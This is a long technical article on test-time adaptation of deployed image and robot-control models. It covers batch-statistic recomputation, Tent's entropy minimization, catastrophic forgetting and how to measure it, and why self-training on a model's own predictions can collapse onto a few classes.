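# Adapting a Deployed Model to Changing Data: Forgetting, Class Skew and Their Remedies

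## What does it mean to adapt a model after deployment?

Developers usually train a machine-learning model once, on a fixed collection of labelled examples, and don't change it after deployment. In test-time adaptation, the model updates itself on the unlabelled inputs it receives while it makes predictions. The aim is to keep it accurate when those inputs no longer resemble the training data. Adaptation sometimes helps a great deal, but it can also make the model less accurate than it would have been without any updates. The baseline for any method is therefore the source model (the model as first deployed), kept frozen so that it never updates.

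Suppose a car has a forward camera and a model that sorts the objects in view into classes such as car, cyclist and pedestrian. Its developers trained the model on images taken on clear days. One evening the car sets out on the motorway in clear weather, runs into fog, and reaches a town after dark. The fog and darkness change how objects look, and the move into town changes how often each class appears. *NOTE* (Gong, Jeong and colleagues, 2022) uses much the same example, in which cars dominate the view on a highway but less so downtown, where pedestrians and bikes appear.

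Bad conditions alone can make a model much less accurate. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision*, a survey by Maharana, Mishra and colleagues (2026), gives scores for a frozen model that was trained on ordinary street scenes and then used to label every pixel of images taken in worse conditions. The score measures how much the model's regions overlap the correct ones, with 100 as a perfect match. The model scored 69.2 in fog and 40.3 at night.

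It helps to write the two changes down. Let x be an input and y its class. The probability of a given pair splits into two factors:

p(x, y) = p(y) · p(x|y)

Here p(y) is the frequency of each class, and p(x|y) describes what inputs of that class look like. Input shift changes p(x|y) but not p(y), as when the same traffic is seen in fog. Label shift changes p(y) but not p(x|y), as when the weather stays the same but pedestrians go from, say, 1 in 100 objects to 25 in 100. The drive into town at night combines both shifts. The camera supplies only a stream of inputs, so neither factor is directly observable. The distribution of those inputs, p(x), is the sum of p(y) · p(x|y) over all classes, and both kinds of shift change it.

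Much of the literature calls input shift "covariate shift" and defines it differently, as a change in p(x) but not in p(y|x), the right answer for a given input. Both definitions cover fog, since a car in fog looks different but is still a car. Some changes fit neither definition. Maharana and colleagues mention a road surface where the same appearance means "safe" in dry conditions but "unsafe" in wet ones, so the right answer changes. A kind of vehicle that was absent from training would be a different problem. Most methods assume that neither of these changes occurs.

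The class mix can also be uneven for a while even if it is balanced overall. A traffic jam fills several minutes of video with cars, even if the day's footage contains every class in fair proportion. When inputs of the same class arrive close together like this, the stream has temporal correlation. Class skew is the broader term for any uneven mix, brief or lasting. Even brief skew matters because adaptation methods usually learn from a small batch of recent inputs, and a batch from a traffic jam doesn't represent the rest of the day's footage.

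### Adapting without labels

The obvious way to adapt a model to fog is to collect foggy images, pay people to label them, and retrain. Many operators do this periodically, and a big advantage is that the model learns from correct answers. But retraining takes time, and until it is finished the car has to drive in fog with the old model.

Domain adaptation doesn't require labels for the new data. It trains the model on the original labelled data together with unlabelled data from the new conditions, so the old labels still supply correct answers. But whoever runs the model often doesn't have the original training data. *Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020) lists bandwidth, privacy and profit as reasons a developer might distribute a model without it. Even an operator who has the data may lack the computing power to process it again while the model is in service. An earlier approach,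 test-time training, adapts the model in use, but only if its developers also trained it on an additional task, such as recognizing how far an image has been rotated, which rules out most off-the-shelf models.

Test-time adaptation in the strict sense uses only the finished model and the incoming inputs. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues set out this problem for a single new condition. Wang, Fink and colleagues (2022), in *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation*, extended it to a stream whose conditions keep changing, with each update carried over to later inputs. Their examples, also from driving, are weather that turns from sunny to cloudy to rainy and a car leaving a tunnel, where the sudden light overexposes the camera. The model receives no signal that a change is coming or has happened. It has to predict immediately, and it normally processes each batch once.

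In symbols, if θ stands for the model's weights and xₜ for the batch that arrives at step t, nearly all of these methods apply some version of

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − α · ∇L(xₜ; θₜ)

The weights start at their original values. Each step moves them a short distance, set by the learning rate α, in the direction that lowers a loss L. In ordinary training, L measures how far predictions are from the correct labels. During adaptation those labels are unavailable, so L can depend only on the inputs and the model's own outputs. Methods differ mainly in the loss they use.

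The rule against using training data is applied loosely in practice. The method in *Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) needs some unlabelled images that resemble the training data before deployment. Niu, Wu and colleagues used 2,000 in their main experiments, though they found a few hundred enough. Maharana and colleagues list many other methods that require stored statistics or a small sample of the original data. An operator who has only the weights can't run these methods, so comparing them with stricter ones is not quite fair.

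### Recomputing the batch statistics

The simplest update involves no learning and relies on batch normalization, a type of layer that Ioffe and Szegedy (2015) introduced in *Batch Normalization* to speed up training. With it, they matched the best image classifier of the time in 7% of the training steps.

A network turns an image into a large number of features, each of which responds to some pattern. Batch normalization puts every feature on a common scale. For one feature, let z₁ … zₙ be its values across all the images in a batch, and across all positions within each image. The layer computes the mean and variance

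μ = (1/n) Σ zᵢ  and  σ² = (1/n) Σ (zᵢ − μ)²

and then replaces each value by

γ · (zᵢ − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. The scale γ and the shift β are weights that the network learned in training, one pair for each feature.

During training, μ and σ² come from the current batch. After deployment, practitioners usually fix them at averages over the training data, so that the prediction for one image does not depend on the other images in the batch. This is sensible as long as the new inputs resemble the old ones. Suppose a feature had mean 2 and standard deviation 1 in training, and fog shrinks all its values to 40% of what they were. An object that would have produced 3 in clear air, which the layer would normalize to +1, now produces 1.2. With the stored statistics, the layer turns 1.2 into −0.8. If the layer uses the mean and standard deviation of the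 foggy batch, 0.8 and 0.4, it turns 1.2 into +1, the same value that later layers would receive in clear air.

Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, argued that much of the damage from blur, noise and weather is a change in the means and variances of activations inside the network. They tested this on ImageNet-C, the standard benchmark for input shift. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced ImageNet-C in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* to measure robustness to common damage rather than deliberate attacks. It applies 15 kinds of corruption, each at five levels of severity, to the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. The corruptions fall into four groups: noise, blur, weather, and digital faults such as heavy compression. The subject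 of each picture stays the same, so the labels remain correct and the class mix does not change.

Recomputing the statistics raised the average accuracy of ResNet-50, a widely used image network with 50 layers, from 39.2% to 50.7%. All 25 of the standard pretrained networks that Schneider and colleagues tried also improved. The method needs a reasonable number of images, because a mean over two or three of them is mostly accident. About 8 were enough to beat the frozen model, and the gain levelled off somewhere after 16 to 32. For smaller batches they blended old and new:

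μ̄ = N/(N+n) · μ_source + n/(N+n) · μ_batch

and did the same for the variance. In this formula n is the number of test images, and N says how many images' worth of trust to place in the training statistics. With N = 16 and a batch of 8, the old mean gets two thirds of the weight. With this setting even a single image brought some improvement.

This assumes that the mix of objects stays about the same from batch to batch. The batch mean reflects both the weather and which objects are in the batch, and the calculation cannot separate the two. This hardly matters on ImageNet-C with well-shuffled images, but it does matter in a traffic jam, where most of the objects are vehicles.

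### Tent: learning from confidence

Tent, the method of Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, recomputes the statistics in the same way and then adds a learning step. Its loss is the entropy of the model's predictions, a measure of how undecided they are. For a prediction that gives each class c the probability p_c,

H = −Σ p_c · log p_c

Suppose the driving model gives an object probabilities of 0.5 for car, 0.3 for cyclist and 0.2 for pedestrian. With natural logarithms, the entropy is 0.35 + 0.36 + 0.32 = 1.03, close to the three-class maximum of 1.10, which occurs when each class has probability 1/3. A prediction of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 has entropy 0.39, and a completely certain prediction has entropy 0. The calculation doesn't use the correct answer, so a prediction with 0.9 for car has the same entropy as one with 0.9 for cyclist, whatever the object is.

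The procedure runs as follows.

1. Before the first batch, discard the stored means and variances. Mark the scale γ and shift β of every normalization layer as adjustable, and fix all other weights. The adjustable ones make up less than 1% of the model.
2. When a batch arrives, pass it through the network, computing fresh means and variances at each layer in turn, and output the predictions.
3. Compute the entropy of those predictions, and work backwards through the network to find how it would change with each γ and β.
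4. Move each of them a small step in the direction that lowers the entropy: γ ← γ − α · ∂H/∂γ, and likewise for β. (A diagram in the original paper prints a plus sign here, which would raise the entropy.)
5. Take the next batch. It is the first to benefit from the update, because the predictions for the current one have already gone out.

Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues offered evidence that more confident predictions tend to be more accurate. In a smaller set of corrupted images, predictions with lower entropy were more often right, and heavier corruption produced higher entropy. Entropy is therefore related to error, but it is far from a substitute for it. Over 75 combinations of corruption and severity, adaptation's effects on entropy and on the true loss had a rank correlation of only 0.22.

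The Tent paper also points out that a model can trivially reach zero entropy on a single input by giving all the probability to whichever class is already ahead. Tent guards against this by making many inputs in a batch share the same few adjustable weights. The choice of weights mattered in the paper's experiments, where updating the whole model never improved on the frozen one. Tent also failed on a hard shift from handwritten digits to photographs of house numbers, raising the error from the frozen model's 71.3% to 79.8%.

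Two related ideas recur in later methods. A pseudo-label is the model's own prediction, treated as if it were the true label. In the example above, the model would take "car" as the answer and train on it. Tent is a soft version of the same thing. The usual training loss is −Σ q_c · log p_c, where q is the true label, and putting the model's own prediction p in place of q gives the entropy, as Wang, Fink and colleagues note. They prefer to take the pseudo-labels from a steadier source, and keep two copies of the model. The student learns from the predictions of the teacher, and the teacher is a running average of the student:

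θ_teacher ← a · θ_teacher + (1 − a) · θ_student

A typical value of a is 0.999, so each update moves the teacher a thousandth of the way towards the student, and one bad batch has little effect on the teacher.

### What adaptation gained

Niu and colleagues compared the frozen ResNet-50 with both updates at the highest severity of ImageNet-C. The table gives the error in per cent for five of the 15 corruptions.

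| Corruption | Frozen model | New batch statistics | Tent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 97.8 | 84.5 | 71.6 |
| Defocus blur | 82.1 | 80.0 | 71.8 |
| Fog | 75.6 | 51.5 | 42.5 |
| Brightness | 41.1 | 34.1 | 32.6 |
| Contrast | 94.6 | 75.9 | 74.9 |

With heavy Gaussian noise, which looks like the grain in a photo taken in poor light, the frozen model classified about one image in 45 correctly. Tent raised that to more than one in four, using no labels and one backward pass per image. The size and source of the gains vary with the type of corruption. For fog, new statistics supply 24 of the 33 points of improvement, which is consistent with fog mostly shifting means and variances. For defocus blur, they supply only 2 of 10, and the learning step supplies the rest.

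These 2022 results, on a 2016 network design, are now dated. Later methods did better on the same network. Maharana and colleagues report an average error over all 15 corruptions of 82.0% for the frozen ResNet-50, 62.5% for Tent and 54.8% for the best method they list. Better training has also reduced the potential gain from adaptation. In 2020, Schneider and colleagues found that recomputing the batch statistics did not help networks pretrained on 3.5 billion Instagram images, and made the largest slightly worse. Many current image models are transformers, which generally use layer normalization instead of batch normalization. Layer normalization computes its mean and variance within a single input, so there are no batch statistics to recompute.

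The test conditions were also favorable. Tent had 50,000 images of a single corruption to learn from, in roughly 780 batches of 64. Niu and colleagues then restored the model's original weights before starting on the next corruption, whereas a model in a car would not be reset when conditions change from fog to darkness.

### Forgetting

A model that keeps its updates can forget what it learned earlier, a problem researchers found in neural networks long before anyone adapted one after deployment. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network on 17 sums that involved adding one, until it answered all of them correctly, and then trained it on 17 sums that involved adding two. After a single round of the new sums, it could no longer answer the old ones properly. Its answers got worse even on 1 + 2 and 2 + 1, which were in both sets. They then simulated a study of human memory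 in which people learn one list of paired items, followed by a second list that gives the same cues new partners. People still remembered about half of the first list after practising the second, but the network retained almost none of it after a comparable amount of practice. The network could learn both lists when it was trained on them together, so the forgetting came from learning them in sequence. Changing the learning rate, adding more units and freezing some of the weights all failed to fix it.

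Roger Ratcliff reported similar losses in 1990, using networks as models of recognition memory, and found that one exposure to new material was enough to cause them. This effect is now called catastrophic forgetting. The main cause seems to be that a network stores everything it has learned in the same weights. Training on new material adjusts those weights to fit it, without checking whether they still fit the old material. The result is a trade-off between plasticity, the capacity to learn something new, and stability, the capacity to keep what is already there, with a frozen model at one extreme because it keeps everything and learns nothing new.

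The trade-off is more severe for a deployed model than it was in McCloskey and Cohen's experiments. The standard remedy is to mix old examples in with the new ones, which an operator without the training data cannot do. The labels for the new examples are also unreliable, because they are pseudo-labels taken from the model's own predictions. Wang, Fink and colleagues describe how early mistakes enter the pseudo-labels, the model trains on them, and it then makes more mistakes.

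The two basic updates differ in how long their effects last. Recomputing the statistics from each batch alone has no lasting effect, because the weights don't change and the first clear batch after the fog lifts supplies clear-weather statistics. Tent's changes to γ and β persist. Although they touch less than 1% of the model, each changed scale or shift acts on every later input that passes through its layer, whatever the weather.

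Adaptation can cause three harms. One is a loss of clean accuracy, meaning accuracy on unaltered inputs like those in the training data. Niu and colleagues criticized earlier work for concentrating on damaged images and ignoring this loss, although a real stream also contains ordinary images.

Another is worse performance on other conditions, whether or not the model has met them before. The driving benchmark gives a mild example. *Shared & Domain Self-Adaptive Experts with Frequency-Aware Discrimination for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) reports results for three trips through the same sequence of fog, night, rain and snow. At night, the frozen model scored 40.3 on every trip, while Tent scored 40.2 on the first, 39.0 on the second and 37.8 on the third. Maharana and colleagues attribute Tent's poor results on this benchmark to the network, a transformer with layer normalization.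 That would explain why Tent gained nothing at the start, but the decline from one trip to the next looks more like damage that builds up.

The last is collapse, in which the adapted model assigns nearly all inputs to a few classes. Some papers use the word for any fall below the frozen model's performance. A collapsed model may be extremely confident and so score well by Tent's measure. A model can move toward collapse even without fog. Gong and colleagues found that most of the existing methods they tested failed badly when inputs of the same class arrived together, as images of cars do in a traffic jam.

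## How much does adapting to one shift cost on clean inputs and on other shifts?

The simplest measure of forgetting is the change in a model's accuracy on the same clean images before and after it adapts to a shift such as fog. When a model passes through several conditions, adapting to one can affect its accuracy on all the others, so researchers fill in a table in which the entry a(i, j) is the accuracy on condition j after the model has adapted to condition i. The table below gives invented accuracies, in percent, for the driving model, which adapts to fog, darkness and snow in that order and keeps its updates throughout.

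| Last condition adapted to | Clean | Fog | Darkness | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (frozen model) | 76 | 40 | 30 | 35 |
| Fog | 74 | 58 | 33 | 38 |
| Darkness | 70 | 52 | 47 | 36 |
| Snow | 65 | 45 | 41 | 50 |

Iftee, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *SloMo-Fast*, condense such a table into a forgetting ratio. Once the model has adapted to condition k, the ratio is

F_k = 1/(k−1) · Σ_{j<k} [ max_{l<k} a(l, j) − a(k, j) ]

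Despite its name, this ratio is an average loss in percentage points. For each earlier condition, the model's present accuracy is subtracted from its best accuracy so far, and the differences are averaged. After adapting to snow, the model has lost 58 − 45 = 13 points on fog and 47 − 41 = 6 points on darkness, so F₃ = 9.5.

The ratio leaves out clean accuracy, which fell by 11 points here. It also leaves out conditions that the model has yet to meet. Adapting to fog happened to raise accuracy on snow from 35 to 38, but adapting to darkness then reversed most of that gain. The ratio also compares the model with its own past best rather than with the frozen model. This model has lost 13 points on fog, yet it is still 5 points better there than if it had never adapted. A frozen model would get a perfect score of 0 because it has no gains to lose.

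### Fifteen corruptions, with and without resets

In 2022, Niu and colleagues measured how much adapting to a corruption reduces accuracy on clean images. They used Tent to adapt a ResNet-50 to each of the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions at the highest severity, and tested the model on the original ImageNet validation images after each one. In one version of the experiment, they restored the original weights before each new corruption, so each result shows the effect of adapting to that corruption alone. In the other, they never restored the weights, so the updates accumulated from one corruption to the next.

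With resets, Tent's clean accuracy was consistently below the original model's. Without resets, accuracy on both clean and corrupted images fell rapidly towards 0% after the first three corruption types, by which point the model had seen 150,000 images and made about 2,350 updates. In the order the paper lists them, those three are all kinds of noise.

When Niu and colleagues repeated the experiment at the four lower severities, Tent lost less accuracy on clean inputs when the corruption was milder, and at each severity it lost more without resets. This loss is avoidable, though. Their own method, EATA, which penalizes changes to important weights, stayed close to the original clean accuracy through all 15 corruptions without a reset.

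Niu and colleagues also combined the 15 corruptions into one mixed stream of 750,000 images, since conditions don't always arrive one at a time. At severity 3, Tent raised accuracy slightly, from the frozen model's 39.8% to 41.5%. At severity 5, it reduced accuracy from 18.0% to 2.3%. Tent had averaged about 43% on the same severity-5 corruptions when it adapted to each one separately, with resets in between.

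Two things changed between the 43% and 2.3% results. Each batch now mixed several corruptions, whose shared mean and variance suit none of them well, and the model ran 15 times as long without a reset. The experiment can't separate their effects. But the severity-3 stream was equally long and equally mixed, and Tent came out a little ahead on it, so the failure seems to have required heavy corruption as well.

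### Losses that fade and losses that persist

Niu and colleagues measured these clean accuracies "via (re)adaptation", meaning that the model kept adapting as it processed the clean images. Even the baseline, the original model's clean accuracy, came from a run with Tent switched on. If a model recovers, its score is an average over the recovery. A car's model could misread the next hundred objects after leaving fog and lose almost nothing on this measure, because the average covers 50,000 images. The continued adaptation strengthens the finding for the run without resets, since Tent's accuracy was near zero even with 50,000 clean images on which to recover.

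It helps to split the loss into parts. Let A₀ be the clean accuracy of the source model. After adaptation, a tester can measure clean accuracy in three ways:

- A_held: keep the weights and the normalization statistics as the last corrupted images left them.
- A_fresh: keep the adapted weights, but compute the statistics from the clean images.
- A_re: let the model continue to update its weights on the clean images.

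The total loss is then

A₀ − A_held = (A_fresh − A_held) + (A_re − A_fresh) + (A₀ − A_re)

The first term disappears with the first clean batch. The second fades as the model keeps learning, although it can be negative, since further updates may make a damaged model worse, and the third persists. Niu and colleagues' figures for clean inputs approximately measure the third term, so they are of little use for judging how the model performs in the first moments after conditions return to normal.

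Kim, Han and Hwang (2025), in *Buffer layers for Test-Time Adaptation*, pointed out that the field had no agreed way to run this test. They tried both held and fresh statistics and recommended fresh ones, arguing that a mean and variance can be computed from unlabelled clean images with no extra overhead. That is reasonable for a system that already recomputes its statistics from each batch, but it would overstate the performance of one that keeps running statistics and takes a while to replace them.

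The most useful numbers come from *AcTTA* (Kim, Han and Hwang, 2026), a later paper by the same three researchers. They adapted a network to the 15 corruptions of CIFAR-100-C in sequence, without resets, and measured its error on clean images after each one. CIFAR-100 contains small photographs in 100 classes, and CIFAR-100-C applies the ImageNet-C corruptions to its 10,000 test images. The table gives the clean error in per cent at four points in the sequence. CoTTA is the teacher-and-student method of Wang, Fink and colleagues.

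| Method | After 1 corruption | After 5 | After 10 | After 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New batch statistics only | 27.7 | 27.6 | 27.6 | 27.5 |
| Tent | 26.7 | 30.5 | 33.7 | 48.4 |
| CoTTA | 34.3 | 34.7 | 33.4 | 34.1 |
| AcTTA | 28.4 | 26.0 | 26.8 | 28.3 |

The first row stays level because fresh statistics carry nothing over between batches. Tent uses fresh statistics too, so the gap between the two rows, which reaches 21 points, must come from its lasting changes to γ and β. Adapting briefly did no harm, and after one corruption Tent was a point better than statistics alone. The loss then sped up. Tent fell 7 points between the first corruption and the tenth, and another 15 over the last five.

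By contrast, CoTTA's clean error barely changes, but from the first corruption onwards it is 6 or 7 points higher than the simplest update's. Measuring only the change would therefore show almost no forgetting. Because a stable error can still be high, a test also needs a fixed reference point. The frozen model would be the natural one, but Kim and colleagues don't give its clean error.

AcTTA adapts the activation functions, the nonlinear steps between a network's layers, by moving the threshold at which each one responds and changing its slope on either side. In this experiment its clean error averaged 26.3%, slightly better than statistics alone. Kim and colleagues attribute this to leaving the pretrained weights untouched, but that can't be the whole explanation, because a shifted threshold affects every later input just as a changed γ does.

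They also argue that forgetting should be a "primary diagnostic" for these methods, where most papers report only accuracy on the shifted inputs. Their own results support this. Tent's error averaged 40.9% over the 15 corruptions, against 46.8% for the frozen model, but on the last corruption, JPEG compression, it was 57.3% against 42.4%. The good early results mask the bad late ones in the average, and the trend is difficult to see even in the separate figures because some corruptions are harder than others. Clean error shows the trend plainly because the test images are the same every time.

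### The cost on the next condition

Losing accuracy on clean inputs also seems to make a model worse at adapting to later data, so the loss can matter even if the model never sees clean inputs again. In the *Buffer layers* paper, Kim and colleagues ran Tent on a long stream from CIFAR-10-W, a collection of web images in the same ten classes as CIFAR-10. These images are closer to real use than artificially corrupted ones, although one of the three subsets was made by diffusion models. Once Tent began to lose accuracy on the original CIFAR-10 images, its accuracy on the stream fell too.

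Kim and colleagues conclude that forgetting damages the features that later adaptation depends on. The same bad updates may instead cause both the forgetting and the poorer later adaptation. The harm depended heavily on batch size. The frozen model's error on CIFAR-10-W was 77.3%. Tent reduced it to 59.7% with batches of 16 images, but raised it to 84.7% with batches of 4.

Kim and colleagues instead put the updates into a buffer layer, a small branch added alongside the early part of the network, and leave the original weights unchanged. With the same loss as Tent, this reduced the error to 30.3% and 41.6% for the two batch sizes and preserved accuracy on the original images much better. They attribute the result to familiar inputs bypassing the branch, but their published procedure adds the branch's output to the network's for every input. An operator could restore the old model by removing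 the branch, but while it is attached, it can alter predictions on clean images too.

Iftee and colleagues ran Tent on the same 15 corruptions under several arrangements. The table gives the average error in per cent for each arrangement, which shows how much earlier updates increase error on later conditions.

| Arrangement | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 43.5 | 46.4 |
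| Tent, reset at each new corruption | 18.2 | 31.1 |
| Tent, never reset | 20.0 | 62.2 |
| Tent, never reset, after a mixed stream | 46.0 | 97.1 |

Carrying the updates over from one corruption to the next raised error by less than 2 points on CIFAR-10-C. On CIFAR-100-C it raised error by 31 points, which turned a clear gain over the frozen model into a clear loss. Tent's error there rose from 37.3% on the first corruption to 93.7% on the last, where the frozen model's error was 41.2%. A model that had first adapted to a mixture of the corruptions did even worse, and its error on CIFAR-100-C was close to the 99% expected from random guessing. This agrees with Niu and colleagues' result on mixed corruptions, and also shows that the harm continues after the mixture ends.

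The exact sizes depend on the experimental setup as well as on Tent. In the AcTTA experiments, which used a different network and batch size, Tent's average error on the same sequence of CIFAR-100-C corruptions was 40.9% rather than 62.2%. The two frozen models were almost equally accurate, so a network's starting accuracy doesn't predict how badly it will forget.

Iftee and colleagues also tracked accuracy on what they call the initial domain through 15 successive shifts. Tent, CoTTA and a later method, ROID, lost more and more accuracy on it. The slower of the two teachers in their own method, SloMo-Fast, lost accuracy most gradually. CoTTA's decline seems to contradict the AcTTA results, where its accuracy stayed level. But the two tests may measure different things, because it's unclear whether the "initial domain" is the clean data or the first corruption. If it is the first corruption,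 CoTTA could be losing what it gained there while its clean accuracy holds steady.

### Robots that did not forget

By contrast, one study found no loss of performance on the original conditions after adaptation. Alfarra, Mazzaglia and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation For Robot Policies*, adapted the controller of a simulated four-legged robot, the Unitree Go2, which had learned to walk on flat ground. They attached increasingly heavy weights to its calf or torso while it adapted. Then they removed the weight, stopped all updates, and had the adapted controller walk on flat ground again. It matched the original controller immediately. This is a stricter test than the one on ImageNet because the robot had no chance to relearn.

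The robot's training had produced two networks. The actor chooses a movement from the sensor readings, and the critic estimates how much reward that movement will eventually earn. Developers often discard the critic after training. Alfarra and colleagues kept it, held it fixed, and adjusted the actor to raise the critic's estimates over B stored observations:

L(θ) = −(1/B) · Σ Q(oᵢ, π_θ(oᵢ))

Here oᵢ is an observation, π_θ is the actor and Q is the critic. This basic version is called QMAX. The full method, TEMPO, adds a term that discourages overconfident estimates from the critic, and a memory that favors the situations the critic scores lowest.

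Three things can't explain why the robot didn't forget. TEMPO's two additions weren't necessary, because QMAX recovered just as completely without them. The number of weights updated wasn't small, since both methods update the whole actor, and Tent forgets badly even though it updates less than 1% of a network. There was also no penalty keeping the actor near its original behavior. Alfarra and colleagues tried one but left it out because, at its strongest setting, it lowered the robot's reward from 16.8 to 15.6 with 4 kg on the calf.

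The fixed critic is a more likely explanation. Tent learns from the model's own predictions, so an update that damages the model also worsens the signal for the next update. The critic learned from real rewards during training and doesn't change afterwards. It can score a movement wrongly under an unfamiliar load, but its scoring doesn't get worse when the actor does.

The updates were also small and rare. The actor received one update every 128 movement steps, at a learning rate of 0.000005. In their CIFAR experiments, Kim and colleagues used the same optimizer, Adam, at a learning rate 200 times as large, 0.001, and updated on every batch. Alfarra and colleagues also adapted a physical Go2 robot for four minutes, at 50 movement steps a second. If the settings were the same, that comes to about 94 updates. Adam moves each weight by roughly the learning rate at most in each update, so no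 weight would move by much more than 0.0005 in total. Even so, the robot followed commands better, and its average score rose from 89.8 to 98.7 out of 150.

Alfarra and colleagues suggest that the changes stay local. When a robot has a weight on its calf, its sensors register joint angles and speeds that would be rare without the load. The actor could learn new responses to those readings without changing the robot's ordinary walk. Tent is less able to keep its changes local, because each γ and β rescales a feature for every image.

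The result covers a narrow range of conditions. Alfarra and colleagues tested the return to flat ground in simulation, after two kinds of added weight. They didn't test it after rough or slippery terrain, or on the physical robot. They also didn't vary the possible causes one at a time, for instance by raising the learning rate until the robot's ordinary walk got worse.

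## Why can a model that learns from its own predictions collapse?

Unlike the robot, which learns from a fixed critic, Tent learns only from the model's own predictions. The failure starts with how a single step changes a single prediction.

### One step on one prediction

The last layer of a network gives each class k a score z_k, its logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ exp(z_j). Raising one logit raises the probability of its own class and lowers the others:

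∂p_j/∂z_k = p_j · (1[j = k] − p_k)

Here 1[j = k] equals 1 if j and k are the same class and 0 if they are not. Applying this to the entropy H = −Σ p_j log p_j gives

∂H/∂z_k = −Σ_j (log p_j + 1) · p_j · (1[j = k] − p_k) = −p_k · (log p_k + H)

A descent step goes in the opposite direction, changing logit k in proportion to p_k(log p_k + H). Suppose the driving model gives an object probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The entropy H is 0.898, and the logits change as follows.

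| Class | Probability | log p | Move of the logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 0.6 | −0.511 | +0.232 |
| Cyclist | 0.3 | −1.204 | −0.092 |
| Pedestrian | 0.1 | −2.303 | −0.141 |

The changes to the logits always add up to zero. A class's logit rises if its probability is above e^(−H), which is 0.41 here, and falls if it is below. The logit for "car" therefore rises even if the object is a cyclist. Kang and Guo (2026) prove in *CAMA* that the most probable class's logit always rises the most, unless all classes are equally probable. If the logits could move freely, five steps at a learning rate of 1 would raise the probability of "car" from 0.60 to 0.93.

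The push is weak at both extremes. It is zero when the classes are level, and it fades again as a prediction nears certainty. At 0.999 for "car", with the rest split evenly, the move is only 0.008. Ma, Li and Xiang (2025), in *Decoupled Entropy Minimization*, trace this to two opposing parts of the entropy:

H = −Σ p_k z_k + log Σ exp(z_k)

Minimizing the first part rewards the leading class, and minimizing the second penalizes each class in proportion to its probability. When the model is nearly certain, these two effects cancel. Ma and colleagues object that the inputs the model is most certain about, which are probably its most reliable, therefore contribute least to the update. The cancellation also leaves a model that has become certain about everything with almost no gradient to move it out of that state.

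### From one prediction to all of them

Sharpening a prediction doesn't change which class has the highest probability. If each input had its own logits, entropy minimization would therefore make the model more confident without changing its accuracy. Tent can raise or lower accuracy because it updates the scale and shift parameters γ and β, which all inputs share.

A small example shows how this can run away. Five cars and five pedestrians are in view, and fog makes one pedestrian look like a car, so the model reports six cars and four pedestrians. Suppose the only adjustable weight is an offset b, which adds to the log-odds of "car" for every object. An object with log-odds z and probability p of being a car pushes b by

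z · p(1 − p)

The push on b is positive for the six objects the model calls cars and negative for the other four. If the model gives its preferred class a probability of 0.73 for each object, the log-odds are +1 or −1 and each push has size 0.197. The average push is then +0.039, so b rises. As it rises, the log-odds of the four pedestrians move towards zero and their pushes weaken, while the six objects called cars push about as hard as before. Once b passes 1, the model calls all ten objects cars and no object pushes b back down. The model now misclassifies four pedestrians it had classified correctly, while its entropy continues to fall.

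With the same split but probabilities of 0.95, the offset rises only to about 0.35, and no prediction changes. It stops there because the "cars" become so certain that they hardly push it, while the slightly less certain pedestrians push it back harder. For a nearly even split, the outcome switches at a probability of about 0.82. A real network has thousands of adjustable weights instead of one, but the example suggests that heavy corruption is so dangerous because it both tilts the predictions towards some classes and makes them less certain.

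*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) reports a similar result for reinforcement learning in which a model grades its own answers. In simulations of a simple, solvable version, the self-assessed reward reached 0.999 in the runs that collapsed, while accuracy fell from 0.80 to 0.50. Collapse became likely beyond a critical problem size, which dropped from 5,750 to 60 when learning on one problem affected the others eight times as strongly.

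Taking pseudo-labels from a teacher that changes more slowly delays collapse but does not prevent it. In the experiments in *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026), models with a running-average teacher still collapsed on very long streams, meaning that their accuracy fell below the frozen model's. This contradicts Maharana and colleagues' survey, which suggests that the teacher-and-student arrangement inherently prevents collapse. A teacher whose weights never changed prevented collapse, and the student could still become more accurate than its teacher. This fits the explanation for the robots, whose critic also never changed.

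### What happens during a collapse

Niu, Wu and colleagues (2023) recorded a collapse in *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World*. They ran Tent on a stream of shuffled ImageNet-C images with Gaussian noise, using a ResNet-50 with group normalization. Group normalization computes means and variances within each image, so misleading batch statistics could not have caused the collapse. At severity 3, the model worked well and the size of the gradient stayed within a stable range. At severity 5, the model's predictions drifted to a single class. As the drift began, the gradient suddenly grew, then shrank to almost zero.

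The shrinking follows from the formula above, since entropy provides no further training signal once a model is certain of every answer. The spike is harder to interpret. Niu and colleagues take it as a sign that certain noisy images produce large gradients, which disrupt the model's adaptation. But gradients from different images partly cancel while predictions are varied, and they could align as the predictions converge, so the spike might be as much a result of the collapse as its cause.

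*Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* (Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues, 2026) compares the true share of a class with the share the model predicted, in per cent, before and after adaptation by entropy minimization. Two of the cases use tissue images from hospitals the model had not seen in training, and two use ImageNet-C.

| Shift | Class | True share | Predicted before | Predicted after |
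|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital 4 | Normal tissue | 49.8 | 62.8 | 52.4 |
| Hospital 5 | Normal tissue | 49.6 | 85.0 | 100.0 |
| Gaussian noise, severity 3 | Christmas stocking | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Fog, severity 5 | Geyser | 0.2 | 25.5 | 99.3 |

Before any update, the model mistook a quarter of the foggy images for geysers, perhaps because fog resembles steam. After entropy minimization, it mistook nearly all of them for geysers. At hospital 4, however, entropy minimization corrected a moderate bias towards normal tissue. Nielen and colleagues explain the difference by where the features of each class end up. Tent doesn't change the final layer, so the boundaries between classes stay fixed during adaptation. If a shift moves many tumor images across the boundary, entropy minimization groups them with the "normal" images and packs that group more tightly.

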